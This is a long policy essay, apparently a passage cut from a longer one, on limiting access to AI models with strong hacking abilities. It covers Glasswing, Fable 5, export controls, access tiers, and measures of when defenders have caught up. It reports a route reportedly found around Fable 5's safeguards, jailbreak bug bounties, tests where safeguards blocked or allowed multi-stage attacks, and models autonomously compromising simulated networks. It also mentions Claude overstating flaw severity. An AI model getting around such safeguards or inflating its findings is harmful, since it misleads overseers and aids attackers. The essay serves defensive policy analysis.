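Defenders who need six months have at most a 68 percent chance of getting that much time under Commey's assumption, and at most a 40 percent chance with a four-month lag. Those who need four years have at most a one-in-seven chance at the measured lags.

A Lawfare piece calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. That is probably right in the long run. But a browser maker that needs three months has better than even odds of finishing before attackers get the capability, so delay still helps the fastest defenders.

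Software makers are among the fastest defenders because they can often send fixes to their users over the internet. But an open-source project usually publishes a fix in its code before the next version reaches users, and attackers can use the published fix to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, although Firefox was the favorable case for defenders when the task was finding flaws. Once a capable open-weight model is available, Firefox users are at risk during the days or weeks between a fix's publication and the update, so a software maker's lead time has to include that delay.

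Business customers take longer to install patches because they have to test them first. Ee and Kraprayoon recall the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024. A cautious hospital administrator who delays a patch is avoiding a real danger, and faster patching would cause more such accidents unless testing also got faster.

Industrial equipment is even slower to update. A water utility can't easily shut down a plant to change its controls, and it needs staff who can supervise a new security tool without interrupting service. Training them can take years. Flaws in hardware can last even longer. Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors, affected chips that can stay in service for decades. Owners can use workarounds, which are much easier to prepare before attackers start exploiting a flaw, so a limit of a few months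 still helps.

A buffer of months leaves little time to develop medical countermeasures. Even with exceptional speed and funding, the first Covid-19 vaccines didn't reach the public until late 2020, and manufacturing and distributing them widely took longer. Vaccines also protect against particular pathogens, so developers can't finish preparing one for a pathogen they haven't identified. The lags measured for hacking may not apply to biology, and AISI says that its results support no inference about other capabilities. The buffer for a model that helps people create pathogens could be longer or shorter than the one for hacking, but defenders would need far more time.

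### How defenders could waste the time

Ee and Kraprayoon use China's experience with Covid-19 to warn about what can happen when defenders don't use a buffer. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but many vulnerable elderly people remained unvaccinated, and the available vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA vaccines. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed. Restrictions on AI could hide a lack of preparation in the same way.

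Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. It would start with triage, since defenders can't protect everything in a few months. They would put water, energy, transport and communications first, and take recovery time into account. A well-protected power grid might recover within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

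They would also give priority to products that many organizations share. According to the security company Mandiant, the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, such as those that connect an office to the internet. Cloud companies and outside security firms also serve many customers already. Starting with shared products and services seems the best use of a short buffer, because a cloud company that improves its own defenses protects thousands of small customers that would never have finished the work in time by themselves.

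A hospital with access to a model still can't use it until someone adapts it to the hospital's systems and shows that it won't disrupt care. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories build digital copies of industrial control systems, so engineers can test defensive tools without endangering a working plant. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on a similar hospital program, which aims to find and patch vulnerabilities automatically.

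The tools then have to reach organizations that lack the staff to install them. Hospitals, ports and utilities compete with banks for security experts, and security companies have little incentive to build products for such small and varied customers. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work inside these organizations, perhaps through a national service program. This job is harder than the comparison with vaccines suggests. The same vaccine works for almost everyone, but two water utilities may run different equipment and software, so engineers have to redo much of the work at each one.

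Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restricted access has drawbacks even when defenders use the time well. Restriction delays useful products, divides organizations into those with access and those without, and makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies, which were already among the best defended.

An open-weight release ends those companies' head start, but it gives everyone else a capable model that no developer can switch off. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in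 a week and a hospital can't. Most hospitals would first have to hire engineers who, like Hugging Face's, can put a new model to work during an attack.

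## What happened when AI models were held back and then released?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It gave no release date but promised to discuss the policy publicly again in six months. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

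OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Defenses were far from complete. OpenAI's own method for spotting GPT-2's writing was right about 95 percent of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Two researchers from Brown University had also published a replica of the full model in August, so the limit no longer kept much from anyone. The case shows how a company may decide to lift a limit, but not how long defenders need to catch up, because it isn't clear there was much to defend against.

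The US Commerce Department's first control on model weights came closer to having a written expiry condition. The department issued the rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required companies to get a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. The control on a closed model would have lapsed once an open-weight model overtook it, because a license could then no longer keep the capability from anyone.

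That condition never applied. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would hold back American innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. The limit ended because of a change of government, not because of the state of anyone's defenses.

### Glasswing's terms

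The record for Mythos is much fuller. Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven other organizations as launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to Mythos Preview to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could search their own and open-source code for flaws. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

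Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It eventually wanted to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale," and to do that, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk. The announcement set no date for a general release, and its only deadline was to report publicly on the project's results within 90 days.

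Anthropic also wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months. It therefore expected the defense lead time to be much longer than the adaptation buffer. If Anthropic had promised to wait until defenders had finished, it might have had to hold the model back for years while competitors released theirs.

### How many flaws did defenders fix?

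By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities rated high or critical, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic withheld most details of the partners' findings so that attackers couldn't use them before users had installed fixes. It gave fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

After Mythos Preview flags a suspected flaw in such a project, an outside security firm or Anthropic tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. Someone then writes a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and the maintainers write a fix. By May 22, the model had rated 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including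 some that nobody had checked, and knew of patches for 75 of them, or 14 percent.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. By custom, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details, and the project was still early in that period. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. But it conceded that the number also reflected "a genuine problem," because its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Several maintainers told the company they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

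Anthropic added that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average can only include flaws already patched, so it doesn't show how long the other 455 would take.

The 90 days have passed, so the first reason can now be checked against later figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the company's May 22 totals, and Anthropic (2026) has since published totals for November 2. Both sets cover flaws of every severity, so they aren't comparable with the 530 and 75.

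| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws with no known patch nearly tripled. Even if every patch had gone to one of the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, at least 967 of them would still have had no known patch 164 days later. The 90-day custom can therefore explain only part of the low count in May.

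Some of the unpatched reports don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sends many reports to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and by November these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 it had sent. Many real flaws hadn't reached the maintainers at all. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 after that review. Some of the rest were already known or unlikely to be fixed, but Anthropic says many others were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

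Outsiders have struggled to confirm the patch counts. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's headline figures with its itemized ledger about five months into the project. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws, but its ledger listed only 202. In June, security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

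Garrity also found that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had overstated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that highly. Garrity was writing for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, so he has a commercial interest too. But if the maintainers are right, defenders have fewer urgent flaws to fix than Anthropic's totals suggest, and a limit that lasted until they fixed the serious ones could be shorter.

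Companies can usually fix their own code faster than volunteers can fix a shared project. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, Opus 4.7 helped patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, even though it was weaker than Mythos. Anthropic explained that these customers were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers.

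Even so, Glasswing's partners seem to have found flaws faster than they could fix them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scans found another 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches were released, which would cover about 7 percent of the flaws if each patch fixed one. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the partner figures come from only 33 reports and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the organizations classified their findings differently.

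Anthropic also counts an open-source flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, even if few people have installed it. Meanwhile, attackers can work quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

### Why Fable 5 came out anyway

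Anthropic made the general release of Mythos-class models depend on stronger safeguards. On May 22, it said it would make such models generally available "once we've developed the far stronger safeguards we need." Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the June 2 announcement that added about 150 organizations to the project, repeated that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards." Both texts describe patching as urgent, but neither makes it a condition for release.

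On June 2, Anthropic also said that it had not yet developed such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other AI developer had either. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it described as "now robust enough for a general release" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*).

Those statements are only a week apart. Anthropic later said that it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the safeguards must have existed in some form on June 2. Perhaps the last tests went well. Outsiders in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which is real evidence in their favor. But Anthropic had not said in advance what result would be good enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards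 had met its standard or the company had relaxed it. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release, and Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that the launch was partly a competitive move.

A developer can meet a safeguard condition by itself, without waiting for hundreds of open-source projects to fix their code. The condition is also reasonable, because if a public model refuses to help with hacking, releasing it adds little danger, no matter how many software flaws remain. But unpatched systems are still exposed to any comparable model without safeguards. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later, which suggests that Anthropic's forecast was too slow for exploit development.

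Fable 5's release left much of the original limit in place. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that there was no clear timeline for giving more vetted users access.

Boehm thought the public release would help defenders far more than Glasswing had. He said a capability that only 200 organizations have "barely moves the needle," but defenders could keep pace with attackers once everyone could use it to examine their own code. However, Fable 5 passed many cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Penn conceded that some of these would be legitimate security work. The release probably helped ordinary programmers more than it helped the defenders Boehm had in mind.

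### The export controls and GPT-5.6

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reports that this was voluntary and that the order expressly did not create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to require licenses for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the move unprecedented.

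According to Gold, the government acted after a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government did not disclose the risks it later discussed with the company. But if Anthropic's description is accurate, the supposed misuse looks much like ordinary defensive work. A hospital's engineers might make the same request about their own software.

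Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Without those details, the company couldn't know what to fix to get the order lifted. Its statement mentions no expiry date either.

The order also cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5, although Anthropic's other models remained available. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. This version, which had fewer safeguards, came back before the public one, presumably because officials could approve its users. On June 30, the department withdrew the controls, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

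Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models and to tell the government about any malicious activity. The company also agreed to work with officials on protocols, standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models." None of the reported terms concerns how many flaws defenders have fixed.

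The reference to future models may be Anthropic's largest concession, because it gives officials a role in releases that the original order did not cover. Reuters reports no end date for the undertakings, so that role could long outlast the controls.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants Congress to establish a transparent process based on technical facts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without switching its models off for everyone. American customers would keep their access, but there would be less pressure to lift the order quickly.

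The government only asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Reuters reports that OpenAI complied and delayed the full public launch. Neither Reuters nor Gold mentions a date or condition for ending the delay. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the government had just forced a competitor to switch off its best models, so refusing may have looked risky.

An informal request can also be harder for outsiders to track than a formal order. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the export controls as in force on June 12 and revoked on June 30. But officials can make and drop an informal request privately, without publishing its terms or announcing that it has ended.

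### From Glasswing to a standing program

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, but not directly. A customer submits code for scanning and receives a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. A person must approve each patch before anyone applies it.

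This could shorten the defense lead time for organizations outside Glasswing. The tool is meant for code that the customer owns. That restriction matters because attackers could also use the tool to find flaws in other people's code. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching and automating parts of the work. The credits address the shortage of repair capacity, which could get worse with wider access to the model.

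On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams access to weaker models with fewer blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describe the new program's three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
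|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analyzing malware, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Also authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Also authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

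All three tiers include Mythos models. People outside the program can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws and search their own source code for new ones.

To test how much hacking ability each level of access gives, Anthropic had Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage attacks five times each. Without program access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68 percent. ETV Bharat reports that the model's success rate without safeguards was 67.6 percent.

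On this test, an organization with Red Team Access gets the model's full hacking ability. At that tier, preventing misuse depends mainly on whom Anthropic admits and how well it monitors them. Some blocks remain on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. Defense Access might reach that many, since Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The higher tiers will grow more slowly. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has already caused delays, and it has no target review time for Specialized Access.

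Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access and didn't need new approval for the models they already used. An urgent response to one model had become a standing program that will also cover new models. General access to Anthropic's models had widened since April, but only vetted organizations could use their full hacking ability.

There may be good reason to keep that limit, since an attack on a power grid can do serious harm even when most software is well patched. That argument supports controlling a few dangerous uses for as long as they remain dangerous, whereas the case for Glasswing was that defenders needed a head start. The program's terms let Anthropic narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees policy violations, and they tighten the login requirements for Defense Access on December 15, 2026. They set no date or level of patching at which the tiers would end.

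## How could anyone tell that a window has opened or closed?

If Anthropic wanted to end its access tiers once defenders had caught up, it couldn't tell when that had happened by testing its models alone. A window is open only while a model can do something dangerous and the world is exposed to it. If every hospital replaced its oldest software tomorrow, hospitals would be much safer even though the model would be as capable as before.

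Researchers have mostly measured what models can do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that such tests identify a hazard but don't establish the risk, because attackers may be unable to use a capability in a real operation and some capabilities do far more damage than others. Corsi and colleagues treat capability as only one of six factors in the offense-defense balance. The others include who can get the system, what safeguards it has and what kind of society it enters.

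### From capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state, which uses them to build a weapon.

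A distribution limit acts on the second step, the spread of the capability. Bernardi and colleagues want more work on the last three steps, where society can adapt even if the capability keeps spreading. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defense makes an attempted use less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage after it has succeeded. For attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples include international justice agreements (avoidance), AI-enhanced cyber defense (defense) and rapid repair plans (remedy).

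Each type of adaptation reduces one term in a simple formula:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose attackers try to break into a country's hospitals 1,000 times a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and do $500,000 of damage each time. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A new model then doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, which raises the harm to $40 million. If better patching brings the success rate back to 2 percent, the harm falls to $20 million. If good backups also halve the damage from each break-in, it returns to $10 million. Measured by expected harm, the window has closed, even though attackers still try twice as often.

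Real inputs are hard to get. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies a more elaborate method to nine risk models, using estimates from human experts and, experimentally, from language models that simulate experts. It calls the results tentative. Such estimates can show defenders where AI helps attackers most, but they are a weak basis for deciding that a limit should end this month instead of next year.

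### Signs that a window has opened

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer network, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

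AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the increase from three to six reflects a real improvement. A model with a 45 percent success rate would have about a one-in-four chance of finishing three or fewer, and about the same chance of finishing six or more. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. The new version had the same name as the old one, so a rule that required testing only when a company launched a new model could have missed it.

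If a limit begins at a fixed score, small differences in that score can determine whether it applies. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, but gave the rate as 68.6 percent in a comparison it published on April 30. A limit that began at 70 percent would have applied under the first figure but not the second.

The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes real attacks difficult. The model starts with access to the network, no security staff are watching, and the network lacks defensive tools. Setting off alarms doesn't lower the model's score. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

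AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Mathur reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

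Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a simulation in which AI models, starting without a login, had to gain administrative control of a research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. The models devised and tested new techniques, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but still no human or AI team to respond to the attack. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But the network had none of the forgotten old equipment that real attackers often exploit.

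AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling," according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More computing power, better tools or a human guide might improve the models' performance. But the floor applies only in similar conditions, and the models' success rate against a company with an alert security team could be much lower.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on computer security, interprets the test similarly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He also thought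 it possible, and "perhaps likely," that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

Tests like this are hard to keep current. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would have more than doubled while AISI built the test.

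AISI's older collection of shorter tests has the same problem. It includes only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight cap on computing. A perfect score can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not by how much.

### Helping people, and helping real attackers

In these tests the models work alone, whereas a human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model, and the other has only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Suppose 4 of 40 novices complete a laboratory procedure without the model and 10 of 40 with it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, though with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

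These trials are especially useful in biology, because growing a virus takes practical skill that a written test can't measure. They are also slow. Participants may need weeks in a laboratory, working with a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen, and a better model may be available by the time researchers have analyzed the results. The results also depend on who takes part. A model may help a novice a great deal and an experienced virologist hardly at all, so researchers can't use a trial on students to measure how much the model helps experts.

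AISI didn't measure human uplift in Zero Energy, so it isn't clear how much the Astra models would add to what a skilled criminal group can already do.

Real attacks provide more direct evidence, but only after someone has been harmed. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

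An increase that large is hard to dismiss, but part of it could come from investigators getting better at recognizing AI use. An investigator who finds stolen files often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the code that took them. As investigators learn what to look for, they will label more attacks as AI-assisted even if attackers haven't changed their methods. The count also doesn't show which model the attackers used. If they used an old open-weight model, a limit on the newest one wouldn't have stopped them.

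Expert opinion is another possible sign. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57 percent of respondents said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. But the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's hacking abilities or tracking how they change, so experts have no agreed measure to base their answers on.

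### Signs that it has closed

It is harder to tell that a window has closed than that one has opened, because a single successful attack can prove that a model is dangerous, but a single failed attack can't prove that defenders are safe. The National Academies compare the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when people connected computers to the internet faster than they secured them. New capabilities were fairly easy to demonstrate then, while security was hard to quantify and often got less attention.

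The table defines some candidate measures and places them in Bernardi and colleagues' framework.

| Measure | What someone would count | Place in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Time to patch | Days from the report of a flaw to a released fix | Defense |
| Share of systems updated | Machines at risk that have the fix installed | Defense |
| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Days from publication of a flaw to the first attack using it | None: it measures attackers' speed |
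| Attacks on maintained targets | Break-ins at organizations that keep their systems up to date | Result of avoidance and defense |
| Recovery time | Hours until an essential service works again | Remedy |
| DNA-synthesis screening coverage | Share of orders for custom-made DNA that sellers check | Avoidance |
| Speed of outbreak detection | Days from the first infection to its discovery | Remedy |
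| Time to a vaccine | Days from identifying a pathogen to protecting an agreed share of people | Remedy |

The first three only make sense together. Suppose two hospital groups have 100 machines each. The first updates 90 machines on day 2 and the other 10 on day 200. The second updates all 100 on day 10. The second group has the shorter average delay, 10 days compared with about 22. But if attackers start using the flaw on day 5, they find 100 open machines in the second group and only 10 in the first. Those 10 stay open for another 195 days.

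A better milestone would be the share of machines still vulnerable when attackers can first use a flaw, and how long they stay that way. Current figures suggest that the share would be high. Serious open-source flaws patched by May had waited two weeks on average for a patch, which users then had to install. Haigh wants organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but in Anthropic's test, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed Windows flaw. If attackers can work that fast, few organizations could meet a milestone that required them to install every patch before attackers had an exploit.

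Defenders would then need protection that doesn't depend on a patch. Haigh also recommends removing unnecessary connections to the internet, watching continuously for intruders and preparing to isolate machines that attackers have entered. A milestone could measure these too. When AISI used AI agents to search for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity. Any organization could run a similar exercise and record how long its staff take to notice the agents.

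Counting attacks on well-maintained systems separates the effects of AI from those of neglect. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* also reports the NCSC's finding that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services.

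Those are familiar routes, and many of the victims may have left them poorly protected. If break-ins rise only at neglected organizations, ordinary maintenance still works, and the main task is to get more people to do it. If they also rise at organizations that install every fix promptly, defenders need something new. To tell which is happening, investigators would have to record how well each victim maintained its systems before the attack, and victims have reason to exaggerate this.

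### Biological milestones

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each one with the sequences of known pathogens and checking who is buying. The share of orders screened is an obvious milestone, but it may greatly overstate the drop in risk, because a buyer refused by one company can try another. If 95 percent of orders are screened, a determined attacker will look for a seller in the remaining 5 percent. A software patch, by contrast, protects the hospital that installs it even if other hospitals do nothing.

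Inspectors could get better evidence by posing as customers and trying to buy DNA that sellers should refuse to supply. The share of inspectors who found any willing seller would be more informative than the share of sellers who refused. Screening also limits access, but to materials instead of models. Using it as a milestone would therefore replace a restriction on many AI users with one on fewer DNA buyers, which may be a good trade.

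If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak ten days later means about ten times as many infections. Health agencies can measure how quickly they found past outbreaks, but only for the ones they eventually found. They could also run drills, such as adding a harmless marker to wastewater and timing how long a laboratory takes to report it.

The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Most of the world waited longer, so the milestone should be the number of people protected, not the approval of a vaccine. A government can only rehearse parts of its response to the next pathogen and estimate how long the rest would take, because vaccine developers may know much more about one family of viruses than another.

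Biology's milestones therefore mostly concern preventing an attempt or limiting an epidemic after it begins. Cleaner indoor air would be a defense in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, because it reduces the chance that a released pathogen infects anyone. Milestones without such measures would omit an entire way of reducing harm, one that works against pathogens nobody has identified.

### Why patch counts mislead

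The number of patched flaws can rise because defenders are catching up or because they are finding more flaws. In Glasswing, both the patches and the backlog grew. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that two British pilot programs helped find and patch over 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. The patches are useful, but nobody can say how much safer those systems are without knowing how many flaws remain.

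Two independent searches of the same program can give a rough answer. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 100:

estimated total = (40 × 50) / 20 = 100

Together the teams have found 70 different flaws, which leaves about 30 still to be found. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

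The method fails if both teams tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they use the same model. Suppose the second team finds 50 flaws, including all 40 that the first team found. The estimated total is then only 50, so defenders would conclude that no flaws remained. An attacker with a different model might still find flaws that both teams missed. Anyone using this measure to end a limit would need searches by different models and by human experts, repeated as better models appear.

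### Why few attacks may not mean safety

A period with few attacks may mean that defenses have improved and the window has closed, but it could also mean that the limit kept the model from attackers or that the defenders were lucky.

Luck is the easiest of these to estimate. If serious attacks occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

e^(−rt)

If serious attacks happen twice a year on average, there is a 37 percent chance that six months will pass without one. The lull would have to last 18 months before that chance fell to 5 percent. For a biological attack that happens once every 20 years on average, the same standard would require 60 years without an attack. Attack counts might eventually help people decide when to end a limit on hacking tools, but they can't do so for limits meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

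Waiting longer doesn't remove the limit's effect on attack counts. While attackers lack a model, the absence of attacks that require it doesn't show how well defenders would handle them. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, attack counts become much better evidence about defenses, but by then the limit achieves little.

Defenders can avoid this problem by testing themselves against the model before attackers have it. Approved testers could use an unrestricted version to try to break into 100 hospitals, with the hospitals' permission, and then try another 100 six months later. If they got into 40 the first time and 5 the second, the hospitals would probably have become safer, whatever criminals were doing in the meantime. Hospitals that volunteer may have better security than the rest, so a government would do better to select hospitals at random and require them to take part.

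Anthropic's Red Team Access already allows authorized break-in tests. But its users test the organizations that hire them, and those organizations have little reason to publish embarrassing results. Someone would have to choose a sample of hospitals, collect their test results and report the totals without identifying any hospital.

### Who could check the answer?

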